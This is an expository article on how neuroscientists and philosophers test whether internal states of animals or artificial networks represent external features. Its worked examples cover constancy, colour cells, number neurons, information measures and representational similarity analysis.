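# Testing Experimentally Whether a System's Internal States Are About the External World

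## What the tests are looking for

A state has aboutness, which philosophers usually call intentionality, if it is directed at or represents something other than itself. When a monkey sees a ripe fruit and reaches for it, something inside the monkey seems to be about the fruit, and the reach ends where the fruit is. If a cloud crosses the sun, the light travelling from the fruit to the monkey's eye changes a great deal, but the monkey keeps reaching for the same fruit. In experiments on aboutness, researchers measure a state inside an animal or an artificial system and test whether it follows something in the world through such changes, and whether it guides what the system does.

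The modern discussion begins with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can go to different targets. Philosophers call this directedness "intentionality", or aboutness. Beliefs, fears and perceptions have it, as does an intention to pick a fruit, so the word has no special tie to intending to do something.

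Brentano was puzzled that the target of a mental state need not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who doesn't. Ordinary physical relations, such as causation, hold only between things that exist. Experimenters can measure only relations of this kind, which is a large part of why aboutness is hard to test for.

### Why carrying information is not enough

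The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever it carries information about. One thing carries information about another when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. This dependence is easy to measure, and the philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of aboutness on a version of the idea. But by this standard, almost everything is about something. The mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature, and a fingerprint carries information about whose finger left it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of heart rate, which carries information about how excited or anxious a person is. Few people would say that a racing heart is about excitement in the way that seeing a fruit is about the fruit. Statistical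 dependence also has no direction, so causes carry information about their effects just as effects do about their causes.

Even when a state seems to represent something, the information it carries is not enough to determine what it represents. Some cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, respond when a bright patch lies next to a dark one at a particular angle. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image on the retina, the boundary between two objects in the world, and a small piece of visual texture. Baker and colleagues point out that if information is all that matters, the cell represents all three at once.

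### Distal and proximal features

Distal features belong to things in the world, such as the ripeness, shape or size of a fruit, or the boundary between two objects. Proximal features belong to the stimulation that reaches the sensors, such as the intensity of light arriving at the eye, or an edge in the retinal image. A retinal signal carries information about both, because the light carries information about the object, but the animal has to deal with the object. *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that organisms need to think about the things that photons bounce off, not about the photons themselves.

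It is hard for a visual system to work out what an object is like from the light that reaches the eye. The amount of that light is roughly the amount falling on the object's surface multiplied by the share the surface reflects, though the air or glass in between also matters. Suppose a fruit's skin reflects 20 per cent of the light when unripe and 60 per cent when ripe. If 100 units of light fall on a ripe fruit in shade, it sends 60 units towards the eye. If 300 units fall on an unripe fruit in sunshine, it also sends 60 units. Nobody could distinguish the two fruits by that number alone. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* illustrates the same problem with a white object in dim light and a grey one in bright light.

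Animals' responses often stay the same because a property of an object stays the same, even though the stimulation varies. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. Certain toads have cells in the optic tectum, a visual region of the midbrain, whose activity normally leads to a strike at prey. The cells respond to small, elongated objects that move along their own long axis, and a strip of cardboard activates them as well as a worm does. Their response tracks the object's size even when its image on the retina grows sixteenfold. An object one centimetre high activates them when its image spans 2 degrees of visual angle, at a calculated distance of about 29 centimetres, and also when it spans 32 degrees, at a calculated distance of under 2 centimetres.

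Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, uses constancy to argue that such states have distal content. Different patterns of retinal stimulation normally cause the toad's response on different occasions, and the object is the only cause present every time, so the response represents the object. One objection is that a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or" also counts as a cause present every time. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, and such a list is not very natural. Balthazar argues from the physics and chemistry of colour that the content stays indeterminate even with this addition.

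An experiment will not end that dispute, which is about what fixes content. But Balthazar makes a smaller objection that has a direct counterpart in the laboratory. If a species evolved under light that never changed, object and light always occurred together, so its history gives no reason to say that its visual system responds to one rather than the other, whatever the system could have done under different light. Similarly, an experimenter who never varies the light cannot claim that a cell responds to the fruit rather than the light.

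### Misrepresentation

Misrepresentation is a state's representing the world as being a way it is not. A monkey that reaches for a wax fruit has, on the natural description, misrepresented it as food. An absent target does not by itself make an error. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, give the example of the belief that Elvis is dead, which is about someone who no longer exists and is nevertheless correct. What matters is whether the world meets the conditions that the state sets for being accurate. (Desires set conditions of another kind. The world may fail to satisfy a desire, but the desire has not thereby got anything wrong.)

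The amount of information a state carries doesn't reveal this sort of error. Baker and colleagues ask the reader to imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who at first reaches left for things on the right. Suppose a fruit is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and an ordinary viewer's internal state shows perfectly which side it is on. That state carries one bit of information. In the prism wearer, the state that used to occur when the fruit was on the left now occurs whenever it is on the right, and vice versa. The state still carries exactly one bit, because swapping the labels loses no information, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side every time.

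People sometimes see electrical sockets as faces. If a brain area responded identically to faces and sockets, its activity would accurately indicate that one or the other was present, so on a reading based only on information, it would never be wrong. The response to a socket counts as a mistake only if the area's function is to detect faces. Artiga and Sebastián conclude in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories relying on information alone do not fully solve the problem of error and also assign content at the wrong distance. They attribute both failures to relying only on information.

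The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that something can misrepresent only if it has a job, or function, that it can fail to perform. Its function is the effect that natural selection preserved it for. She considers this necessary for aboutness but not sufficient, which is sensible, because a heart can fail to pump but is not about anything. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that biological failure and inaccuracy are different things. His objection seems partly right, because an animal whose alarm system goes off at every rustle will usually be wrong about predators but may live longer, since fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than missing a predator. So an experimenter who wants to label a state as an error has to say what it was supposed to be accurate about, and cannot infer that just from whether the animal did well.

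### The variables

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues set out a notation that makes these questions easier to handle. Their example of a person who looks at an apple and decides whether to eat it applies to the monkey with little change.

- The target feature, *s*, is the feature of the world that the internal state is suspected of representing. Here it is the ripeness of the fruit.
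- A nuisance feature, *n*, is any other property that varies with the stimulus and could explain the response instead, such as the lighting, the viewpoint or the colour of the leaves behind.
- The internal state, *r*, is a measured pattern inside the system. It might be the firing rates of a few hundred neurons, or the activations in a layer of an artificial network.
- The behaviour, *b*, is what the system does in response, such as a reach, an eye movement or a choice.

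The hypothesis under test is a causal chain:

target feature (*s*) and nuisance features (*n*) → stimulation at the sensors → internal state (*r*) → behaviour (*b*)

The target *s* and the nuisance *n* both act on the internal state *r* through the same stimulation, so they are easy to confuse. Which feature counts as the nuisance depends only on the research question. In a study of how monkeys judge the time of day, the lighting would be the target and the fruit would be the nuisance. Calling *r* an internal state does not presuppose that it represents anything, since the experiment is meant to test whether it does.

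A real brain has side branches that the chain leaves out. Pohl and colleagues describe a region that merely receives spillover from *r*. Its activity would track the ripeness of the fruit and predict whether the animal reaches, because ripeness drives both the activity and the reach, but the region would do nothing to cause the reach. A region that monitors the animal's own movements would be just as misleading, because its activity could also correlate strongly with reaching without causing it.

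### Three levels of claim

Researchers who say that a brain area "represents" something may be making claims of very different strength, which Baker and colleagues sort into three levels.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. Heart rate qualifies, and so does every layer of an artificial network, which represents the network's input.

At Level 2, the state has to be usable. The information should bear on something the system is trying to do, and it should be in a format that later stages could read. Both conditions depend on assumptions. Wall texture is irrelevant to a rat running a maze but relevant to one looking for a place to climb out. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but it is so mixed with other information that a simple readout cannot extract it. Researchers usually take "simple" to mean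 linear, that is, a weighted sum of the activity, because a single further stage of neurons could compute one. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's output to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

Level 2 also helps explain why a visual system has so many stages. Processing cannot add information about the fruit to what the retina supplied, and it generally loses some, but the later stages put what remains into a format that is easier to use.

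At Level 3, the state has to be used, meaning that it has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour. When a monkey judges the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many of its neurons carry usable information about the direction of individual dots, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the judgement. The case that the middle temporal area (MT) represents motion at this level is strong, because interfering with it changes the monkey's decisions. A state that supplies working memory also counts as used, even if the animal never acts on what it remembers.

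Baker and colleagues insist that the three levels are not a ranking. Someone who has memorised a foreign sentence by sound alone has an internal state that does little for them now but will do much more once they learn the language, and a Level 3 researcher would miss it. Work at Level 3 can also leave unsettled what a state represents. Biologists have known for decades that activity in the frog's optic tectum makes it strike at prey, but they still argue over whether that activity represents frog food or small moving objects. For the question of the monkey and the fruit, though, evidence at one level does not substitute for evidence at another, and researchers do not always distinguish the levels. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some respondents placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their published claims, and none reported the reverse.

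### Two families of test

One family of experiments holds the target feature fixed and varies its appearance. The experimenter shows the monkey a ripe fruit in sun and in shade, near and far, then does the same with an unripe fruit, and compares the internal states. If the states evoked by ripe fruit resemble one another across these conditions and differ from those evoked by unripe fruit, they track something distal. Representational similarity analysis compares the states for every pair of stimuli. Cross-condition decoding trains a classifier to detect ripeness from states evoked in sunlight and tests it on states evoked in shade. These Level 2 tests can show that the states carry information about the fruit in a usable form that holds across changes of light, but not that anything in the monkey uses it.

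The other family of tests examines what the state does, and so aims at Level 3. Experimenters may present the same stimulus repeatedly and check whether small fluctuations in the internal state predict what the animal will do. They may also alter the state directly, by stimulating or silencing neurons, and check whether behaviour shifts as the supposed content implies. In a well-known case that Pohl and colleagues cite, stimulating MT neurons that prefer one direction of motion made monkeys more likely to report that direction. Altering the state gives better evidence, because activity in a region that only receives spillover could predict behaviour even though altering it would not change behaviour.

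A state can pass one kind of test and fail the other. It may track the fruit accurately and have no effect on anything. It may also drive behaviour without representing much. The essay in The Transmitter gives the example of the muscle stretch reflex, a circuit that responds to the lengthening of a muscle without needing to represent it or make the information available to the rest of the nervous system. The case for aboutness is strongest when the same state passes both kinds of test for the same target feature.

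### Why students of consciousness care

Much of the interest in such tests comes from people who want to know which animals, patients or machines are conscious. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, do not define consciousness directly, because every attempt to do so runs in a circle through words like "feeling" and "awareness". They describe healthy conscious experience by five features instead:

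- **Qualitative richness:** experience comes in many distinct kinds, such as colour, sound, smell and touch.
- **Situatedness:** the subject experiences its own body as placed within a particular scene and time.
- **Intentionality:** experience is about something other than the neural activity that produces it. A person can be conscious of exploding fireworks, and nothing in the brain explodes.
- **Integration:** the elements of a scene come as one whole.
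- **Dynamics and stability:** experience changes all the time, yet the world seems to hold still when the eyes move.

On their account, intentionality depends on the brain interpreting its inputs, which means inferring what in the world caused them. The monkey faces the same problem with the fruit and the light, which is why experiments on constancy appear in arguments about consciousness. Although nobody can observe another creature's experience, experiments can test whether its internal states behave like inferences about distal causes.

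Pennartz and colleagues say the five features characterise consciousness "though not necessarily uniquely". That caution is clearly needed for intentionality, because people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field, can still act on visual representations of what is there. Morgan and Piccinini go further and argue that representations of the general type neuroscientists find in brains also occur in plants, which they take to be mindless.

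## Choosing a feature and stimuli that separate it from its appearances

Both families of test depend on the choice of stimuli. If every ripe fruit in an experiment is also red, a state that follows redness will look exactly like a state that follows ripeness, and no later analysis can tell them apart. So experimenters have to plan the stimuli before they record anything, in roughly this order:

1. Name the target feature precisely enough that someone else could sort the stimuli by it.
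2. List the rival features that could drive the same response.
3. Vary the target and its rivals independently, so that nobody could guess one from the others.
4. Include cases where different objects send the sensors the same input, and cases where the same object sends them different input.
5. Hold back some appearances, and use them only to test the finished analysis.

### The ripe green apple

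Pohl and colleagues use an example about apples to show what happens when experimenters leave a rival feature off their list. In an imagined study of ripeness, the experimenters use a variety of apple whose red fruit tend to be ripe and whose green fruit tend to be unripe. They find a neural response that distinguishes ripe apples from unripe ones and conclude that it represents ripeness, though it represents colour. A better experiment would use a variety that may be green even when ripe. The experimenters would then find that the response carries no information about ripeness among apples of the same colour, but still carries information about colour among equally ripe apples.

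A hypothetical example shows how easily an experimenter can mistake a response to color for a response to ripeness. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second to red apples and 10 times a second to green ones. If the experimenter shows 50 ripe red apples and 50 unripe green ones, the firing rate predicts ripeness perfectly. Adding 50 ripe green apples lowers the average rate for ripe apples to 25, but the average for unripe apples is still 10, so the cell still seems to track ripeness if the experimenter compares only the averages. Only a comparison of ripe and unripe green apples exposes the mistake, because the cell fires 10 times a second to both. Adding 50 unripe red apples, from a variety that reddens early, brings both averages to 25.

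Colour is the obvious rival to ripeness, but Pohl and colleagues also list the apple's age and the colour of its packaging. Packaging is easy to control because the experimenter can put any apple in any box. Age is harder because apples ripen as they get older. Cold storage slows ripening and ethylene gas speeds it up, so an experimenter who thinks to separate the two can obtain old unripe apples and young ripe ones. Nobody can prove that a list of rivals is complete. An experiment that controls for these three shows only that a state follows ripeness rather than colour, age or packaging, and the state might still follow smell.

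The experimenter should also hold back a whole appearance from training, such as every apple under orange evening light, rather than only a random tenth of the trials. A classifier trained on apples in sunlight and in shade might learn two unrelated patterns, one for each kind of light, and would then still score well on new recordings made in sunlight and in shade. It can succeed under orange light only if the states evoked by ripe apples have something in common that extends to a light it wasn't trained on.

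### Matching the input

Matching the input from different objects is difficult. A round plate seen at a slant casts an elliptical outline on the retina, and an elliptical plate seen head-on can cast the same one. Morales, Bax and Firestone used this fact in nine experiments that asked people to distinguish a circle from an ellipse. In every experiment, people responded more slowly when the experimenters rotated the circle until its outline had the same proportions as the ellipse's than when both shapes faced the viewer. The experimenters concluded that people perceive an object's "perspectival shape", roughly the shape it presents from where the viewer is, as well as its true shape.

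Burge and Burge (2022), in *Shape, Perspective, and What Is and Is Not Perceived*, object that the conditions differed in more than the outline. In the hard condition, people had to rely on cues weaker than a difference in outline, such as the circle's darker shading or its visible edge, so slower responses are to be expected. Accuracy also fell, from 98.5 to 94.6 per cent in the first experiment. Matching the shading and edges as well would make the two images identical, and nobody could then tell the circle from the ellipse. Burge and Burge call the experiments "uncontrollable" for this reason.

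If two objects send the same input to all of a system's sensors, its internal state will be the same for both, apart from differences due to noise or memory. Such a pair can show which objects the system confuses, as a monkey confuses wax fruit with real fruit, but not whether a state tracks the object itself rather than its appearance. To test that, the experimenter must match the part of the input suspected of driving the state and let another part differ.

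### Perceptual constancy

The light from a single patch does not settle what colour the patch is, so colour constancy often depends on light from the patch's surroundings. de Souza Filho's *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality* gives the example of a grey coffee cup that looks uniformly grey, although its lit side sends much more light to the eye than its shaded side. According to the survey *Perceptual Constancy*, the textbook account is that constancy is simply a kind of stability. Since a dead neuron is also stable, an experiment must also show that the state changes when the object's property changes.

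Balthazar describes a simple mechanism for colour constancy. Two surfaces fill a viewer's field of view. One is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and the other is grey and reflects half. Under a light of intensity 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. When the light dims to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. The white surface in dim light sends the same amount as the grey one did in bright light, so a system that judged each surface by the amount of light it sends would mistake white for grey. But the white surface still sends twice as much as the grey one. A system that treats the brightest surface in view as white, and scales the rest against it, identifies both surfaces correctly in both lights.

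*On Perceptual Constancy* argues that perception neither achieves nor aims at full constancy, and that what matters is enough stability to guide action. Requiring identical responses would therefore exclude many states that follow the object well enough, which is one reason to use a graded, numerical measure of invariance. A state that follows the object may also carry plenty of information about viewpoint. Burge and Burge point out that a person reaching for a plate needs to know its orientation as well as its shape, and that even the higher visual areas retain viewpoint-dependent information, so finding the viewing angle in a neural response does not show that the response fails to represent the plate.

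### What a constant state is about

Philosophers have used constancy to answer the distality problem of why a perceptual state is about an object rather than about the light or retinal pattern through which the object caused it. Burge (2010), in *Origins of Objectivity*, uses constancy to separate perception from mere sensation. On his view, stimulation at the body's surface wholly or largely explains a mere sensation, but to explain a perception, a scientist has to say how it represents the world. An organism has perceptions if it can represent something as the same despite large differences in stimulation.

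De Souza Filho thinks that constancy is necessary but not sufficient. His "dual proposal" sets one condition on what produces a state and another on what the state does:

- The state must remain constant when the external feature is present, despite variety in the stimulation.
- The system must use the state as a stand-in for that feature, in behaviour that succeeds when the feature is really there.

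Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and lead them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. The bacteria satisfy the second condition because they use the alignment as a guide to safe water, but they fail the first because only one kind of stimulus produces the alignment. He argues that vervet monkeys satisfy both. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and pythons, and they give the eagle call for eagles at various distances and angles. When monkeys on the ground hear it, they look up or run into the trees.

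He defends the constancy requirement by appealing to explanation. If an animal escapes from eagles a hundred times, with different light reaching its eyes each time, a scientist could describe a hundred separate causal chains. Saying that the animal represents an eagle explains all the escapes together, and it predicts what will happen when an eagle arrives from a new direction. Experimenters can test this kind of prediction with held-back appearances. His treatment of honeybees is less convincing. He credits them with a constancy mechanism because they can still treat a flower as a source of nectar after its colour or shape changes. But bees are good at learning new colours, and learning a new sign of nectar is different from seeing a colour as the same under a new light.

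The two conditions in the dual proposal match the two families of test quite well. Varying the appearance tests the first condition, and predicting or altering behaviour tests the second.

A critic can still say that a constant state is about a disjunction, a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or". Schulte rules out such lists as unnatural, but Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, finds this ad hoc because nothing else in the theory requires it. He also thinks Schulte's focus on constancy is too narrow, because the same argument works for any state that several different inputs can produce, including inputs to different senses, such as the sight and sound of a rattlesnake.

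Garson prefers a reply that he takes from Dretske. If a kangaroo rat detects rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can learn to detect them by smell as well, then the list of stimuli that produce its snake state is open-ended. The list is finite at any moment, but it differs from rat to rat and grows with experience, so no mechanism shared by the species has the function of responding to any particular list. The snake, however, stays the same throughout. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, answers that Garson's criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative is not viable, partly on empirical grounds. Dretske's reply does seem limited to states that an animal can learn to connect with new stimuli. It would not cover a toad that responds to prey at many distances but cannot learn any new sign of it.

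Balthazar's objection is harder to answer because it doesn't need a list of properties joined by "or". When the light dims in the example of the two surfaces, less light comes from the white one, but it is still the brightest patch in the image. Being the brightest patch is a property of the stimulation, and it is present every time the system correctly registers white. Schulte could say that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest of several patches, because it doesn't involve a comparison. Balthazar answers that the physical basis of colour involves comparisons too. An electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy equals the gap between the electron's present orbital and a vacant one. An electron with a gap of 2 electronvolts can absorb visible light, but one whose only gap is 4 electronvolts cannot.

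In response to this dispute, the experimenter can treat any property of the stimulation that a critic names, including a relation between patches, as another nuisance feature that the state might be tracking instead of the target, and then look for stimuli in which that property varies independently of the target. This will not settle the philosophical question, because a critic can always propose that the state is about the disjunction of all the remaining patterns. But a state that keeps tracking the object through appearances that nobody used in the analysis is much better evidence than one that tracks it through two kinds of light.

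### Colour constancy in single neurons

The neuroscientist Semir Zeki used this kind of design in work on macaques published in 1983. His display, devised by Edwin Land, was a patchwork of coloured papers lit by three projectors, which supplied long-wave, middle-wave and short-wave light. By adjusting the projectors, Zeki could make a green paper reflect the same mixture of light to the eye that a red paper had reflected a moment earlier.

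As a simplified example with two kinds of light, suppose red paper reflects 60 per cent of long-wave light and 20 per cent of middle-wave light, while green paper reflects 20 per cent of the long-wave light and 50 per cent of the middle-wave light.

| Projectors (long, middle) | Red paper sends | Green paper sends |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 30, 10 | 10, 25 |
| 150, 20 | 90, 4 | 30, 10 |

The green paper in the second row reflects exactly the same light as the red paper did in the first. People still see it as green because the light from all the other papers has changed too.

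Zeki placed one paper at a time in the part of the visual field a cell responded to. In the primary visual cortex, he found cells that preferred long-wave light and responded to a paper of any colour if it reflected enough of that light. In area V4, a later visual region, he found cells that responded only to the red paper, even when papers of other colours sent the same mixture of light to the eye. The responses of these V4 cells matched the colour that a human observer reported. If the experimenter used only white light, the cells in the primary visual cortex would seem to represent red, just as the colour cell seemed to represent ripeness.

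The monkeys were under anaesthetic, so the experiment couldn't show what they would have done with the information, and it used human colour vision as the standard for what counted as red. It also matched only the light from one paper, so a V4 cell might have been responding to the contrast between that paper and its neighbours, which is how Balthazar's mechanism would work. The result therefore rules out the local mixture of wavelengths as an explanation of the V4 responses, but not every property of the image.

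### Number, and what varies with it

Number is even harder to isolate, because changing it also changes other properties of the display. Four dots of a given size cover twice the area of two. Halving the area of each of the four dots keeps the total area the same, but then the larger number always comes with smaller dots. Their combined outline is also about 41 per cent longer, because smaller dots have more edge relative to their area. Four dots spread over the same region are twice as dense as two, and keeping the density equal means doubling the region's area. No single set of displays can equalize all of these properties.

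In 2002 Andreas Nieder, David Freedman and Earl Miller therefore used several sets of displays. They trained monkeys to look at a display of one to five items, wait, and judge whether a second display contained the same number. In the standard displays, the size and position of the items varied. In the control displays, the experimenters equalised the items' total area, total circumference or density, or changed their shapes or arrangement. Roughly a third of the neurons they recorded in the lateral prefrontal cortex were tuned to number. For example, a neuron that fired most to three items fired less to two or four, and still less to one or five. This tuning stayed largely the same when the appearance of the displays changed.

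The logic is the same as with the green apples. A neuron that responded only to total area would lose its tuning in the displays with equal area, and one that responded only to density would lose it in the displays with equal density. Researchers later found number-tuned neurons in the parietal cortex as well, and Pohl and colleagues treat this as one of the field's canonical examples. (Whether monkeys rely on such neurons to judge number is a separate matter, which researchers can test by inactivating them.)

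Critics doubt that these controls are enough. Each control rules out one alternative cue but leaves others, so a neuron or a person might still rely on a mixture of cues. Titia Gebuis and Bert Reynvoet found that people's judgements of number shifted with visual properties such as area, even when those properties did not predict number across the experiment. In 2017, Tali Leibovich and colleagues went further, arguing that number is so closely tied to other magnitudes that experiments had not established a separate sense of number.

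Experimenters can estimate the influence of rival cues instead of trying to eliminate them. In 2015 Nicholas DeWind and colleagues varied number, dot size and dot spacing across a wide range of displays, then fitted a statistical model to people's choices. Number had the largest influence, and size and spacing had smaller influences. This method seems better than adding another control set, because it can detect a mixture of cues as well as a single cue. The result also fits the findings of Gebuis and Reynvoet, since a judgement can depend mainly on number and still be biased by area.

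Part of the dispute may be less deep than it looks. The total area of the dots divided by their average area equals the number of dots, so if a brain combined those two cues in that way for every kind of display, it would have worked out the number. The critics' case is strong only if the mixture of cues differs from number in some displays, and experimenters can look for those displays. The results on single neurons show that none of the controlled properties alone explains the tuning, but they are weaker evidence that number alone explains it.

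### The cost of tight control

Separating a feature from its rivals requires stimuli unlike most of what an animal encounters. Suppose an orchard has 45 ripe red apples, 5 ripe green ones, 45 unripe green ones and 5 unripe red ones. The cell that responds to colour would identify ripeness correctly for 90 of the 100 apples. With equal numbers of all four kinds, it would do no better than chance. The balanced set can show what drives the cell, but not how useful the cell would be to a monkey looking for food.

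A dependence that appears in the laboratory may also fail outside it. Balthazar's mechanism gives perfect constancy as long as the light is even and a white surface is in view, so an experimenter who always provided both would never see it fail. But if a light of intensity 3 falls on the white surface and a light of intensity 9 falls on the grey one, the surfaces send 3 and 4.5 units to the eye, and the mechanism treats the grey surface as white. Shadows make light uneven in most natural scenes, so a system that relied only on this mechanism would often be wrong.

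A monkey rewarded for months for judging number, with stimuli whose area gives no clue to it, may develop responses that wild monkeys lack. In nature, area is a fairly good guide to number, since four animals usually take up more of the view than two. In 2013, Pooja Viswanathan and Nieder recorded from monkeys that had never learned to judge number and still found neurons tuned to it. For other features, experimenters can add a second set of stimuli sampled from the animal's normal surroundings and check whether the responses still depend on the feature. The rival features will vary together again in that set, so it cannot replace the controlled one.

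## Measuring whether internal states stay alike when the feature stays the same

Once the stimuli separate ripeness from light, the experimenter can record the state that each fruit evokes in each light and compare the recordings. They will never match exactly, because firing rates vary slightly even when the same fruit is shown twice in the same light. The experimenter therefore needs one measure of how closely the states follow the fruit and another of how much the light still affects them. Researchers calculate such measures from amounts of information, distances between states, the success of classifiers, and how responses weaken with repetition.

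### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty. If a variable *x* takes several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H(x) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If a fruit is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, its ripeness has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90 per cent of the fruit are ripe, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a person who always guesses "ripe" will usually be right. If every fruit is ripe, the entropy is zero.

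The conditional entropy H(s|r) is the uncertainty about the target feature *s* that remains, on average, for someone who knows the internal state *r*. Mutual information is the uncertainty that *r* removes:

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

Suppose an observer starts with even odds on whether a fruit is ripe, looks at the neurons, and is then 90 per cent confident of the answer. The observer's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the neurons supplied 0.53 bits of information. Mutual information is symmetric, so learning whether the fruit is ripe removes just as much uncertainty about the neurons.

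### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Half a bit is a lot of information about a coin toss but very little about which of a thousand fruits is in view. Pohl and colleagues therefore divide each amount of information by the amount there was to get, which gives measures that run from 0 to 1:

- **Sensitivity**, I(s;r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the target feature that the state removes.
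- **Specificity**, I(s;r)/H(r), is the share of the state's own variability that the target feature explains.
- **Conditional sensitivity**, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), is sensitivity for someone who already knows the nuisance feature. It is high if the state can distinguish ripe from unripe fruit within a single kind of light.
- **Invariance**, 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), starts from the variability that remains in the state once the target feature is fixed. It is 1 if the nuisance feature explains none of that variability and 0 if it explains all of it.

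(In medical testing, "sensitivity" and "specificity" are the rates at which a test gets positive and negative cases right. The mathematics there is quite different.)

In a hypothetical experiment with a flawed design, half of the fruit are ripe and half of the scenes are sunny, but on 90 per cent of trials ripe fruit appear in sunshine or unripe fruit in shade. The experimenter records a cell that fires in sunshine and is silent in shade, whether or not the fruit is ripe, so *r* always matches *n*.

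Someone who sees the cell fire knows that the scene is sunny and can be 90 per cent sure that the fruit is ripe. That leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness, so the cell's sensitivity to ripeness is 0.53. An observer who already knows the light still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the fruit, and seeing the cell removes none of it, because the cell's firing adds no information beyond the light. Conditional sensitivity is therefore 0/0.47, or 0. An observer who instead knows whether the fruit is ripe has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the cell is firing, and learning the light removes all of it. Invariance is therefore 1 − 0.47/0.47, which is also 0.

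The same flawed stimuli would give these results for the first cell and three others:

| What the cell does | Sensitivity | Specificity | Conditional sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the light exactly | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the light, with random errors on 10% of trials | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Copies ripeness, with random errors on 10% of trials | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1 |
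| Has a separate firing rate for each combination of ripeness and light | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |

A cell that copies the light exactly has the same sensitivity and specificity as one that copies ripeness with occasional errors, so these two measures can't show which feature a cell follows, but the conditional measures can.

The unreliable copy of the light has an invariance of 0.69, although it tracks only the light. Its random errors add variability unrelated to the light, so the light accounts for a smaller share of the total. An experimenter could therefore make a cell look more invariant by recording it badly, and high invariance means little unless conditional sensitivity is also well above zero. The cell with four firing rates has the opposite problem, an invariance of 0 even though anyone who knew its code could read ripeness from it perfectly in either light.

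If ripeness and light varied independently, the first two cells would have a sensitivity of 0, which would remove the flaw. If they always occurred together, H(s|n) would be zero, and conditional sensitivity would be 0/0, which is undefined. *Introduction to the topical collection ‘locating representations in the brain’* (Robins and De Brigard, 2024) takes an example of such a pair from the philosopher W. V. Quine: every animal with a heart also has kidneys.

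These measures are hard to calculate directly from brain recordings. A hundred neurons, each either active or silent, have about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and an experimenter may have only a few hundred trials. If every pattern occurs just once, each one perfectly identifies the stimulus that came with it, and a naive calculation gives a sensitivity of 1 even for pure noise. Researchers can detect this by shuffling the data, which means pairing the recorded states with the stimuli at random to destroy any real relation between them, and then repeating the calculation. In this example, the shuffled data also give a sensitivity of 1, so the original result is not evidence that the states and stimuli are related.

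### Representational similarity analysis

Instead of estimating probabilities, an experimenter can measure how far apart the states are. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), the paper that proposed the method as a general framework for neuroscience, describes it as a way of relating brain activity, behaviour and computer models without having to match each neuron to a part of the model. The procedure has five steps:

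1. Show each stimulus several times and average the patterns of activity that it evokes.
2. Calculate the distance between the average patterns for every pair of stimuli.
3. Arrange the distances in a table with one row and one column for each stimulus, called a representational dissimilarity matrix.
4. Write down the matrix that a hypothesis predicts and correlate it with the measured one.
5. Shuffle the stimulus labels many times and see how often a shuffled matrix fits the hypothesis as well as the real one.

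Suppose an experimenter shows objects A and B under lights 1 and 2, and records the firing rates of two neurons. In one system, the rates are A1 = (5, 1), A2 = (5, 2), B1 = (1, 5) and B2 = (1, 4), where A1 is the response to object A under light 1. In another, they are A1 = (5, 1), A2 = (1, 5), B1 = (5, 2) and B2 = (1, 4). We measure the straight-line distance between two states, so in the first system A1 and B1 are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, apart.

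| Pair | What differs | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Light | 1 | 5.7 |
| B1 and B2 | Light | 1 | 4.5 |
| A1 and B1 | Object | 5.7 | 1 |
| A2 and B2 | Object | 4.5 | 1 |
| A1 and B2 | Both | 5 | 5 |
| A2 and B1 | Both | 5 | 5 |

In the first system, the mean distance is 1 between states evoked by the same object and about 5.0 between states evoked by different objects, so the states vary mainly with the object. In the second system, the mean distance is about 5.1 for the same object and 3 for different objects, so the states vary mainly with the light. The hypothesis that only the object matters predicts a distance of 0 for the two pairs of states with the same object and 1 for the other four pairs. The correlation between these predictions and the measured distances is 0.98 in the first system and −0.50 in the second.

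The pattern of firing across the two neurons distinguishes the objects in the first system, but an experimenter who looked only at the average rate would miss this, because it is 3 for both A1 and B1.

The information measures would also not distinguish the systems. Without noise, each system has four distinct states, and each state identifies both the object and the light, so sensitivity is 1 and invariance is 0 in both. The distances between states do differ, because changing the light moves the state only slightly in the first system but a long way in the second. If noise made the firing rates fluctuate by a unit or so, an observer could still distinguish A from B in the first system but would often confuse them in the second.

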